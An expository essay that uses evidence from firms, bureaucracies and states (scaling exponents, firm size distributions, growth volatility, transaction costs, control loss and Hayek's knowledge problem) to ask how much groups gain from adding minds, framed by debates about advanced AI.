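# Large firms, bureaucracies and states as evidence on returns to aggregated cognition

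## The question, and how returns to added minds are measured

Firms, government agencies and states combine the skills of many people. A large company or ministry holds far more knowledge than any one person could. It employs thousands of engineers, lawyers, accountants and scientists, and it keeps working when any of them leaves. But larger organisations have not pulled steadily ahead of smaller ones. Small firms regularly take markets from large ones, and no company or state rules all the others. The record is mixed even in war, where size ought to matter a great deal. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted the winners of conflicts between very unequal opponents, and the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »*, a reading note on his book, reproduces the count. The weaker side won 11.8% of these conflicts between 1800 and 1849, and 51.2% between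 1950 and 1999. Over the two centuries together, the stronger side won about seven in ten.

People who write about advanced AI draw opposite lessons from the record of large firms, bureaucracies and states. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) looks for holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One, in the forum version of the essay, is that organizations far more capable than any individual already exist and seek power, and that people have kept them more or less under control. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default* (Bowkis, 2025) finds similar comfort in humanity's control over nation states. A reply to Grace, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that companies are the wrong comparison because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any of them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer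 Anthropic, uses the analogy as a warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagines a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027. Others, including Glen Weyl in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), hold that governments and corporations already display superintelligence. These readings rest on different guesses about how much a group gains as it adds minds.

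### More minds, better minds, faster minds

Returns to aggregated cognition are the additional achievement a group gets from having more minds, better minds or faster ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguished collective, quality and speed superintelligence. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Organizations can hire more people and, up to a point, more talented people, but not people who think fifty times as fast. Their history is therefore mostly evidence about number, somewhat about quality, and hardly at all about speed.

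The distinction matters because number, speed and quality can have very different returns. A task whose steps must be done in order gains little from an extra worker but a great deal from a faster one. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imagined AI companies with the same total computing power. The normal one has 4,000 staff and a year to work. The slowest has 800 staff, none above today's median, and a week. The fastest has 200,000 staff, all world-class, and the equivalent of fifty years. To isolate the effect of number, they assume that effective labor grows as headcount to the power 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, and to the power 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Each step then multiplies effective labor by only about three, although the second multiplies the staff by fifty. Greenblatt's best guess is that the fastest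 company would still make progress around 20 times as quickly as the normal one, and most of that gain must come from speed and quality. The authors present these figures as guesses, but the example shows how someone can believe in steeply falling returns to headcount and still expect a great deal from AI.

Returns to quality may fall too. François Chollet, an AI researcher whose conjecture Noahpinion discusses, compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further work changes little. He allows that machines would still have other kinds of advantages.

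### Total output, output per head, and winning

A common way to describe returns to number is the formula

output = constant × N^β

where N is the number of people and the constant is what one person produces alone. The scaling exponent β carries the information. One percent more people bring roughly β percent more output, and a newcomer adds β times what the average member produces. Above 1, output per head rises with size; below 1, it falls.

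| β | Output with 10 times the people | Output per head | Output with 100 times the people | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times | 40 times | 0.40 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 100 times | unchanged |
| 1.15 | 14 times | 1.4 times | 200 times | 2 times |

Writers on the subject sometimes confuse total output with output per head. If total output grows as N^β, output per head grows as N^(β−1), so a slope of 0.8 for production is equivalent to a slope of −0.2 for productivity. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, point out that faster-than-proportional growth is a far stronger claim about productivity than about production. It requires a β above 2 for productivity but only above 1 for production.

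The exponent can also change with group size, so one measured in teams of ten is a poor guide to a ministry of 10,000. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) describes groups whose output grows faster than headcount up to about 30 to 50 members. Beyond that, output grows in proportion to headcount or more slowly, because the human brain can keep up only a limited number of contacts.

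The measured exponent also depends on what is counted as N. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training teams of AI agents, compares many published exponents, including about 0.65 for the pulling force of small groups, 0.77 for net income against sales in listed American firms, and 1.12 for total wages against population in American cities. The 0.77 figure uses sales as N rather than a number of people. For its own measurements, the paper counts the one to eight specialists in each team and leaves out the leader. If output had been exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, including the leader, that choice alone would have produced an apparent exponent of about 0.73.

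Success against rivals follows its own arithmetic. Economists describe it with a contest success function, which turns the efforts of the two sides into each side's chance of winning. In the older of the two versions that Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares, the chance depends on the ratio of the efforts:

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

C₁ and C₂ are the efforts, and m sets how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose that effort equals output, β is 0.8, and one body has ten times as many people as its rival. Each of its members produces 37% less than each of the rival's, but together they bring 6.3 times the effort. The larger body then wins about 72% of the time if m is 0.5, 86% if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 3. In general, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the headcounts raised to the power β × m, so returns to headcount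 can increase in conflict even when they diminish in production.

The formula also partly explains the puzzle about domination. With many contestants, each one's chance of winning is its own term divided by the sum of all the terms. If a body ten times the size of each of twenty rivals competes against all of them at once, with β at 0.8 and m at 1, it wins only 24% of the time, though that is about six times as often as any single rival.

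Hirshleifer's own alternative makes the chance depend on the difference between the efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)])

Here k has the role that m had before. If k is 0.02, a side that makes no effort against an opponent's effort of 100 still has a 12% chance of winning, or gets 12% of the prize. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits struggles in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor tires, while the ratio version suits an open battlefield. A large body's advantage therefore depends on the kind of contest as well as on the body's β.

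### Success can be the cause of size

So far we have assumed that β is known. In practice, researchers mostly estimate it by comparing large groups with small ones, and successful groups grow. A firm with a good product hires more people, so its later size partly reflects its earlier ability, and the old staff's achievements appear in the comparison as an effect of adding new staff.

Returns to added minds are hard to measure even in open-source software, which volunteers write in public, with a complete log of who contributed what. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects, counting the contributions and active developers in each five-day window. They found an average β of about 4/3, meaning that twice the developers went with about 2.5 times the output. They acknowledge a survival bias, since their projects were top performers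 from a much larger population. The short window is also a problem, because a burst of interest in a project may raise both counts at once.

Sornette and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve cooperation. Contributions are so unequal that a few people produce most of the total, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers who contribute more than r falls as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1, then total output grows with exponent β = 1/μ. The apparent return to adding people is then largely a return to the quality of the top contributors. For the Apache web server, they estimate μ at about 0.92, which implies a β near 1.1. The direct estimate of β was 1.5, so unequal contributions seem to explain only part of it.

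Ingo Scholtes and colleagues, at the same university, examined 58 projects and found a β below 1 in every one. Both teams attributed the conflict to the choice of projects, since Scholtes's team had included only those with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each team's method to the other team's projects. Sornette's method gave a β above 1 for 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method gave a β below 1 for 130 of Sornette's 159, so the method mattered more than the sample. Sornette's team had averaged slopes only from periods in which they were statistically significant, which excluded slopes near zero and raised the average. Scholtes's team had included each project's first months, when one or two founders may upload code written long before. This lowers the slope because a tiny team appears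 to have produced a huge output. After Gut and Goldman adjusted both methods, one still gave a β above 1 for about 85% of the projects and the other for about 37%. An exponent estimated from observational data therefore deserves little trust until someone has tried to estimate it with a second method.

Selection can also make larger teams look worse. A field study in nuclear power plants, *The Influence of Individual and Team Cognitive Ability on Operators’ Task*, found that operators in larger teams performed worse. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the team's average mental ability. They suggested that leaders of struggling teams ask for more staff, and concluded that raising average ability helps more than adding people.

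Arreguín-Toft's sample of wars also has a selection problem. In Hirshleifer's difference version, one side can sometimes rationally commit nothing and let the other win. When a small state gives way without fighting, the large state's success is not counted as a war won. The wars that are counted are likely to include many in which the weaker side had reason to think it could win.

The cleanest remedy is to assign group size at random. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) did this with 47 teams of 1 to 32 online workers. Each team had an hour to map typhoon damage from the same 1,567 tweets. The researchers scored the maps from 0 to 1, rewarding real events and penalizing false ones. Bigger teams scored higher, but output per person appeared to fall. People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working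 alone.

Mao and colleagues then compared the teams with equal numbers of people who had worked alone, pooling the individuals' reports and scoring each pool as if it were one team. Small pools generally did better than real teams of the same size. From 16 people up, the real teams did better, with an average score of 0.535 against 0.348, because errors accumulated in the pools. The experiment thus found both lower output per head and a clear advantage for large teams in the same task. It covered one hour's work, with only four teams at each of the two largest sizes, and the estimated flattening of the curve was not statistically significant. A score capped at 1 also has to flatten eventually, however well a team works.

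### Size brings more than minds

Random assignment is rarely possible for firms and never for states. Without it, a second difficulty is that large organizations also have more money, equipment and legal powers than small ones. A state can tax and conscript. A big company can outlast a price war, buy a competitor or hold a patent portfolio. If a big company outperforms a small one, its additional thinking may have contributed little.

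Omitting one factor can greatly change the measured returns to added staff. Watanabe, Takayasu and Takayasu (2012), in *Relations between allometric scalings and fluctuations in complex systems*, analyzed 529,291 Japanese firms and found that typical sales grow as the number of employees to the power 1.3, so ten times the staff went with about 20 times the sales. But larger firms also have more suppliers and customers. Among firms with the same number of business partners, the exponent on employees was 0.9. Ten times the staff then went with only about eight times the sales, so sales per employee fell with size instead of rising.

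The true figure may not be 0.9. If the additional employees find the additional customers, holding the number of partners fixed removes part of what those employees achieved. But if the partners came first, because of an old brand or a good location, 1.3 includes gains the staff did not produce. The data don't show which happened, and they leave out buildings and machines.

For states, the same problem can hide the benefits of size. A great power usually has commitments in several parts of the world and sends only a fraction of its strength to any one war. If a small opponent defeats that fraction, the result is fairly weak evidence about what all the great power's people and resources could have done together.

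## How large firms get and how fast they grow

Firms are easier to study than states because there are millions of them and tax offices and census bureaus count them. The American data fit neither of the patterns we would expect if output per head changed steadily with firm size. If it rose, the largest firm in an industry could undercut its rivals and keep growing. If it fell, large firms would lose business to small ones until most firms were close to some modest best size.

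### The distribution of firm sizes

Most early work on American firm sizes relied on companies listed on the stock market, which leaves out nearly all small businesses. Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, used data on the whole population of tax-paying firms. He found that the share of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, a pattern called Zipf's law. It is a special case of the power law

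P(size ≥ s) = constant / s^ζ

with ζ equal to 1. A lower ζ means more giants. (ζ describes how common large firms are, and is a different quantity from the scaling exponent β.) Axtell's estimate of ζ, as Gabaix (2008), in *Power Laws in Economics and Finance*, reports it, was 1.059, with a standard error of 0.054.

Axtell's 2001 preprint, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, contains census counts of firms by size for 1997. The table below adds up these counts from the largest firms down and compares the totals with Zipf's law, scaled to match the number of firms with at least 365 employees.

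| Employees | Firms with at least this many | Number under Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,183,870 | 1,628,700 |
| 41 | 266,060 | 198,600 |
| 365 | 22,311 | 22,311 |
| 3,281 | 2,499 | 2,482 |
| 29,525 | 232 | 276 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 31 |

Under Zipf's law, firms ten times as large are a tenth as common, so each tenfold range of firm sizes employs about the same number of people in total. For example, firms with 10 to 100 employees together employ about as many people as firms with 1,000 to 10,000. The economy had fewer of the very largest firms than Zipf's law predicts, which Gabaix suggests may be due to antitrust law.

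Axtell fitted a straight line to counts on logarithmic scales, which makes it hard to tell a power law from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve. Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, fitted both distributions to confidential census records of all private non-farm firms with employees. The lognormal fitted better, even far into the upper tail. This changes the estimate of how rare very large firms are, but there is still no standard firm size, since one standard deviation in their fitted curve for 1997 corresponds to a factor of 5.7 in size.

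### Growth at random

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, a firm of 10,000 people is as likely to grow by 20% in a year as a firm of ten. This assumption, together with a minimum firm size, is enough to produce Zipf's law.

Suppose that every year a third of firms double in size and two thirds halve, except that firms at the minimum size stay there instead of halving. Above the minimum, expected growth is zero, since ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1. The size distribution stops changing when as many firms move up from size s to 2s as move down from 2s to s. A third of the firms at s move up and two thirds of those at 2s move down, so the flows balance when there are half as many firms at 2s as at s, which is Zipf's law. All firms in this model are equally well run, and the largest ones became large by luck.

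The minimum size is essential. Without it, sizes spread out forever and the distribution becomes an ever wider lognormal. With it, Gabaix shows that

ζ = 1 / (1 − minimum size / average size)

If the smallest firm has one employee and the average firm has 20, ζ is 1.05.

Exit can do the same job as a minimum size. Suppose firms close at a rate δ, whatever their size, and small newcomers replace them. Let g be the average growth rate of surviving firms, relative to the average size of all firms, and v the spread of growth rates. Then ζ solves

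gζ + (v²/2) ζ(ζ − 1) = δ

If new firms are tiny, surviving firms must grow at almost exactly the rate δ to make up for closures. When g equals δ, ζ = 1, which is again Zipf's law.

These models explain the shape of the distribution better than they describe individual firms. Axtell (2006) objects in *Firm Sizes* that sizes in a standard random-growth model fluctuate quite differently from those of real firms. The evidence also supports Gibrat's law only approximately. In *Scaling behavior in economics*, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996) studied all listed American manufacturers from 1974 to 1993 and found no significant relation between sales and average growth. The estimated slope was below 0.01 in magnitude, and its sign changed from year to year. Still, with a slope of 0.01, a firm ten times as large as another would grow about 2.3 percentage points faster each year, enough to become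 twenty times as large in 30 years. Earlier studies they review differ on the sign of the relation, and two that measured size by number of employees found that larger firms grow slightly more slowly.

### Steadier growth in larger firms

Growth rates vary less among large firms than among small ones, though average growth may barely depend on size. Stanley, Amaral and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, examined all listed American manufacturers between 1975 and 1991. The spread of growth rates among firms with similar sales was smaller at higher sales levels, following a power law over seven orders of magnitude. In the companion study, Amaral and colleagues found that the spread is proportional to sales^(−0.20).

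This decline is surprisingly slow. In the data, a firm with 10,000 times the sales of another has about a sixth of the spread. If a large firm were a collection of equal and independent units, good years in some would cancel bad years in others. The exponent would then be 0.5, and the larger firm would have a hundredth of the spread.

One explanation is that the units of a firm move together because they have the same boss. Buldyrev, Amaral and colleagues (1996), in the second part of *Scaling behavior in economics*, model a company as a tree in which every manager has z subordinates. The head decides how much the units should grow or shrink. Each manager follows the policy from above with probability Π, and otherwise sets a new one for everybody below. With perfect obedience, all units move together and size brings no extra stability, so the exponent is 0. When Π is below 1/√z, the units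 behave as if they were independent and the exponent is 0.5. In between,

exponent = −ln Π / ln z

With ten subordinates per manager, an exponent of 0.20 requires Π to be about 0.63. In a company with 100,000 basic units, a decision then passes through five levels and reaches any given unit unchanged only about 10% of the time. On this account, even loose control is enough to make the parts of a large firm grow and shrink together.

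The same exponent could have another cause. A firm that makes most of its money from one product is poorly diversified, however many other products it sells. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, tested models built on this idea with newer data. They confirmed the exponent of 0.20 but rejected the explanation in its present form. The models predict more extremely volatile firms than actually exist. They also predict that a large firm's growth, measured against its own usual volatility, follows a bell curve, but real firms have extreme years more often than a bell curve implies.

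The management explanation has difficulties as well. *Universal features in the growth dynamics of complex organizations* finds that the growth of national economies becomes steadier with size at the same rate as that of firms, even though no chief executive runs a national economy. *Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems* (2017) reproduces the pattern among firms in most sectors but not in utilities or finance. The slow decline in volatility with size is well established, but
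its cause is still unknown. A big company is much less protected against bad years than its number of divisions would suggest.

### How long companies last

Size and age also protect companies from disappearing less than one might expect. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. In every business sector, about half of any group of companies had disappeared after roughly a decade. The risk of disappearing in a given year was about the same for old companies as for young ones. At that rate, one company in eight would last 30 years and one in a thousand would last a century, though the researchers note that very long-lived companies may be more common than a constant risk implies. Amaral and colleagues found that an American manufacturer's chance of leaving the database was also nearly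 independent of its size.

However, firms often disappear without failing. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the exits, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. When one company buys another, the buyer gets bigger, and much of the acquired company's staff may carry on under a new name. Large firms' share can therefore grow even when many firms disappear.

### The rising share of the largest firms

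American business has become much more concentrated. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to show that the share of all corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations has risen from 70% to 97% since the early 1930s, and the share held by the top 0.1% from 47% to 88%. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms held about 20% of assets in 1909 and more than half by the 1970s.

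This is the best evidence in the record that size is an advantage, but it doesn't show a single firm pulling far ahead of the rest, because the top 0.1% consists of thousands of companies. Kwon and colleagues point out that studies of a few giants, such as the 20 largest firms, tend to find weaker trends. They also note that concentration in the market for a particular product or place can fall while national concentration rises, because large firms expand into one another's markets. The series ends in 2018, so it doesn't cover the growth of AI companies since then.

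Concentration can rise without increasing returns. In Gibrat's original model, which has no minimum size and no exit, luck alone makes firm sizes more unequal every year. Assets are also a poor measure of how many people a firm employs.

Using census data since 1982, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that sales had become more concentrated in the large majority of American private industries. Their explanation, which does not rely on luck, is that globalization and easier price comparison make customers more sensitive to price and quality, which moves business towards the most productive firms. These "superstars" have high profit margins and spend a small share of their income on wages. Productivity and innovation also grew faster in the industries that concentrated most, which is hard to reconcile with weak antitrust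 enforcement being the main cause.

The production function that Autor and colleagues use to illustrate the argument is

output = z × labor^α × capital^(1−α)

Here z is the firm's efficiency. Doubling both labor and capital exactly doubles output, so returns to scale are constant. Superstars are large because their z is high, and growing larger does not raise it. The paper also mentions ways that size itself would give a firm an advantage. Walmart, for example, invested heavily in software to track its supplies and stock, and a smaller chain would have had fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

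Headcount has grown less. Firms with more than 5,000 employees had 28% of American jobs in 1987 and 34% in 2016. Autor and colleagues warn that job shares understate the rise of superstar firms, which often have high sales with relatively few workers. This is an important qualification to the evidence on returns to added minds, because part of these firms' success comes from needing fewer people.

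### Research and innovation

Research is the part of a firm's work that depends most directly on thinking, and small firms seem to be very good at it. *Product Innovations by Young and Small Firms* (2019), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports 0.88 new products per employee in a group of firms with a median of 15 employees, and 0.021 in a group with a median of 1,000. Multiplying by the medians gives about 13 products for the typical small firm and 21 for the typical large one, which has 67 times the staff. Taken literally, that is a β of about 0.1. But the count gives a minor gadget the same weight as a new jet engine, and most employees of a large manufacturer don't work on new products.

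Comparing results per dollar of research spending avoids the second problem, and small firms still get more from each dollar. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *A Reprise of Size and R&D*, start from the common findings that, within an industry, larger firms do more research but get less from each dollar of it. They show that these findings can arise because large firms spread the cost of research over more sales, which is an advantage of size. Many economists had concluded from the same findings that size is no advantage in research.

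In a made-up example, two research projects would each produce one patent and save a firm $1 on every unit it sells. The first costs $50,000 and the second $500,000. A firm selling 100,000 units a year would save $100,000 a year from either, so it carries out only the first. A firm selling a million units would save $1 million a year from either, so it carries out both. It gets two patents for $550,000, less than a fifth as many per dollar as the small firm. Yet in the first year it gains $1.45 million after costs, compared with $50,000 for the small firm. The large firm gets fewer patents per dollar because it also carries out a project that would lose money for the small firm, not because it is worse at research.

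Measurement may also exaggerate the small firms' lead. Kim, Lee and Marschke (2009) warn in *Relation of Firm Size to R&D Productivity* that small firms may under-report their research spending, which would inflate their patents per dollar. Cohen, Levin and Mowery (1987) found in *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* that size explained less than 1% of the variation in how much of their income businesses devote to research, while industry explained nearly half.

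The kind of innovation changes with firm size. *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations* (Akcigit and Kerr, 2018) distinguishes internal innovations, which improve a firm's existing products, from external ones, which take it into new product lines. Using census and patent data, it finds that internal innovation grows moderately faster with firm size than external innovation. A patent-citation test in the working-paper version indicates that the work of small firms and new entrants does relatively more to help others innovate. Large firms may well produce more innovation in total, but they lean towards improving what they already sell. This is sensible for a company that sells a lot, and it leaves room for newcomers with different products.

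### Constant returns across firms, and within one

Where large and small firms compete, roughly constant returns (β close to 1) fit the record better than strongly increasing or decreasing returns. If β were 0.8 for every firm, a firm of 10,000 people would produce a quarter as much per head as a firm of ten, and could hardly pay the same wages and charge the same prices. If β were 1.15, it would produce 2.8 times as much per head, and the small firm would struggle to survive. Some large firms can make up for lower output per head with machines or market power, and some small ones serve customers that nobody else wants. But gaps of this size across the whole economy would be hard to reconcile with growth rates that hardly depend on size.

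That conclusion applies to firms at the sizes they have reached, and it may not hold for a single firm that suddenly hires ten times as many people. A sensible firm stops hiring when the next recruit would cost more than they bring in. A firm with a better product or a more able manager can grow larger before it reaches that point. A very good firm of 10,000 people and an ordinary firm of ten can therefore have similar output per head, even though output per head would fall in either firm if it expanded much further.

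Even if no single size is best for all firms, many firms could each have reached a limit of their own, and growth statistics can't easily rule this out. In another of their models, Buldyrev and colleagues assume that every company has its own natural size, which changes only slowly, and that its sales drift back toward that size whenever they stray from it. The model reproduces the distribution of yearly growth rates that Stanley and colleagues found.

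## Why firms stop growing: transaction costs and loss of control

The idea that each firm has its own limit goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who began by asking why firms exist. If prices coordinate an economy well, thousands of independent people could build a car by trading parts and hours of work. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) answered that trading itself is costly, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. Economists now call these expenses transaction costs. An employment contract avoids many of them, because the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for a wage, and the employer can settle the details later.

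### Coase's stopping rule

Coase gave three reasons why one big firm doesn't produce everything, even though firms save on trading costs. Organizing another activity may cost more than organizing the last one. An entrepreneur with more to oversee may make worse use of people and machines. And a large firm may have to pay more for staff, because some people would rather run a small business than a department.

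A firm therefore takes on activities until organizing one more would cost as much as buying the result from outside. Suppose a bicycle maker spends $100 a week dealing with the supplier of each part it buys. Managing the production of one part in-house would cost $10 a week, a second part would add $20, a third $30, and so on. The firm makes nine parts and buys the rest, though making the tenth would cost the same as buying it. Coase expected the cost of organizing to rise faster when activities are far apart, unlike one another, or exposed to changing prices.

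Economists have since explained the benefits of bringing work inside the firm better than the costs. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, illustrates the benefits with an oil refinery. A refinery supplied by ship can switch to another well. If the oil comes through a desert pipeline instead, the well, the pipeline and the refinery are of little use without each other, and separate owners could quarrel endlessly over the price. A single owner is the obvious solution, but Crémer notes that Coase gave very little guidance on measuring the costs of a merger.

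### The puzzle of selective intervention

The American economist Oliver Williamson doubted that the usual explanations identified any such cost. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he imagines a firm that buys another and tells the acquired firm's managers to carry on as before. Headquarters intervenes only where this brings a net gain, for example by pooling the two firms' cash. The merged firm can then do everything the separate firms did, and a little more. Even an overstretched boss could run it, by leaving most decisions to the managers who already made them. If such selective intervention worked, mergers would stay profitable until one firm owned everything.

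Williamson argues that a firm can't buy a business and keep everything else the same. An owner who sells her supply business to a customer might stay on as manager and keep the division's profits as an incentive. But she no longer owns the machines, so she gains by running them hard and skipping maintenance. The buyer, meanwhile, sets what the division charges the rest of the firm and how its costs are counted, so it can shrink the profits it promised her. Both sides can foresee these problems, so they settle for a salary and regular checks. The salary makes her more willing to adapt to the buyer's needs, but gives her less reason to cut costs or innovate.

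Williamson himself points out the gap in this argument. Many suppliers already have salaried managers and scattered shareholders, so they have no owner's motivation to lose in a merger. For these cases he turns to office politics. After a merger, promotions may depend less on merit. Managers overrate their ability to handle complicated problems and interfere too much. Firms give failing departments second chances that they would refuse an outside supplier, and managers trade favors to keep those departments open. These problems are plausible, but Williamson concedes that some are speculative and that the evidence is not well developed.

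Later theorists made the argument more precise. Crémer explains that in the older theory of contracts, the boss writes a contract and then does nothing more. A merged firm could never do worse than two separate firms, because it could copy any contract they might sign. In every explanation of why a merged firm might do worse, the boss can also act after signing. In Michael Riordan's version, the boss of a merged firm controls the accounts and would rather manipulate the results than pay a very large bonus, so a promise of one is worthless. This shows that a merger can do harm, but not that the harm is large enough to stop a firm growing at 10,000 people instead of a million.

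The puzzle of selective intervention remains in dispute. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, calls it one of the most difficult notions in the theory of the firm. One piece of evidence is the hearing-aid maker Oticon's experiment with a very flat organization, which was hard to sustain because of interventions from the top, according to *More on Selective Intervention*. The essay also suggests that a steep hierarchy can help, because top managers who know less about what happens below them find it harder to meddle.

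### How much of an order survives

In 1967 Williamson proposed another limit on firm size, which applies even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing. He took the idea from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a message or copied a drawing one after another. In one case, eighteen successive copies turned an owl into a recognizable cat. Orders moving down a hierarchy and reports moving up are distorted in the same way. If 90% of a leader's intention survives each layer, about 59% (0.9⁵) survives five layers, and Williamson called the part that is lost "control loss".

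Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate his model. Every manager has s subordinates, and a share c of the intention survives each step down. Nobody repairs the damage further along. Pay rises by a factor b with each step up, and the firm can sell any quantity at the same price. A firm with n levels then has s^(n−1) production workers, and

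profit = p(cs)^(n−1) − w sⁿ / (s − b)

Here w is a production worker's wage, and p is what a worker who carried out the leader's intentions perfectly would earn for the firm, after materials. The last term is approximately the wage bill, including managers. Each new level multiplies the wage bill by s but output only by cs. Profit peaks where

c^(n−1) = (w/p) × s/(s − b) × ln s / ln(cs)

In a made-up example, each manager has ten subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. Production workers earn $50,000 a year, p is $100,000, and 90% of the intention survives each step.

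| Levels | Production workers | Share of intention that reaches them | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 73% | $14 million |
| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | $68 million |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | $23 million |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53% | −$5.7 billion |

The firm should stop growing at five levels, yet output per worker falls only slowly with size. The scaling exponent β is 1 + ln c / ln s, or about 0.95, which is hard to distinguish from the roughly constant returns in the data on firms. Small losses at each layer are enough to stop growth because the firm pays full wages for work that is less and less useful.

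The limit is also very sensitive to c. If 95% of the intention survives each step instead of 90%, the best firm in this example has eleven levels and ten billion production workers, more than the world's population. So a modest improvement in communication would remove the limit in practice, at least until the firm ran out of customers or recruits.

Williamson came to think that his own model doesn't solve his puzzle. It assumes that headquarters runs everything, so all information passes through every layer. A firm that leaves its divisions alone avoids most of the loss of control. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed that the limit also depends on how managers supervise. If employees can't tell when someone is checking their work, the number of layers doesn't limit the firm's size.

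Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject that result because they think it depends on brave assumptions, and argue that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a boss with poor information asks poor questions and gets worse answers. Control collapsed in eight of the ten runs they report, at unpredictable times. But it never collapsed in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions. They found this unrealistic and made the answers deteriorate faster, so their conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

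### A test on American manufacturers

*Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) tested Williamson's ideas on 784 listed American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as the base year. Larger firms had more levels of hierarchy, as expected. But the number of levels, the study's proxy for distorted communication, had no statistically significant effect on growth or profitability.

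Other costs of size did appear to matter. Firms whose leadership appeared insulated grew more slowly, and firms whose incentives appeared weak were less profitable. Economies of scale raised large firms' profits and partly offset these effects. Canbäck and colleagues conclude that the advantages and disadvantages of size roughly cancel out over a wide range of sizes, which would explain why large and small firms coexist.

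But the measurements are crude. Company age and officers' tenure were proxies for insulation, and research spending as a share of sales was a proxy for weak incentives. Under ordinary accounting rules, research spending lowers current profits regardless of its effect on motivation. Firms also choose how many levels to have, and badly organized ones may have become too small to be in the sample. The result gives reason to doubt that garbled orders are the main limit on big manufacturers, but it can't rule that out.

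### Knowledge that never reaches headquarters

Even with perfect communication, headquarters would lack knowledge that nobody thought to send. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle, which customer is about to leave, or which truck has room for another crate. Statistics leave most of this out because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. The facts may also change before a central office can collect them and issue orders. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make decisions that depend on this knowledge.

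Those people also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Users then use less without knowing which happened. A department that gets its tin free from headquarters gets no such signal. A large firm can imitate the market by charging its departments for materials, but then it faces Williamson's problem that headquarters sets the charges.

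The Soviet Union came closest to running a whole country as one firm. Its planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a balance for each major product, listing in physical units how much each source would supply and each user would receive. Ministries turned the plan into targets for factories. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories with targets in tons were making the heaviest chandeliers they could. Planners could measure output by weight, but those targets left out nearly everything buyers wanted from a lamp.

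Soviet farming offers a rough comparison between household plots and collective farms. In the 1970s, household plots took up about 3% of the sown land and produced around a quarter of farm output. These figures overstate how productive the plots were, because families used them for valuable crops and animals, and often fed the animals with grain from the collective farms. Families also had better incentives, since they could keep or sell what they grew, as well as better local knowledge. Central planning also had successes. The Soviet Union industrialized quickly and launched the first satellite in 1957. Planning worked best when leaders had a few clear priorities, and worse when it had to supply millions of different goods to people whose wants kept changing.

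Some socialists replied that planners had only lacked computing power. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in 1967 that an electronic computer could solve the equations of a planned economy almost at once. In the 1990s Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell added that most products need only a few others as inputs, which makes the equations for a whole economy far easier to solve than their number suggests. This is a good answer to the claim that the arithmetic is impossible. Hayek, however, accepted that economists had worked out the mathematical conditions for the best use of resources. He objected that no planner could have all the facts to put into the equations.

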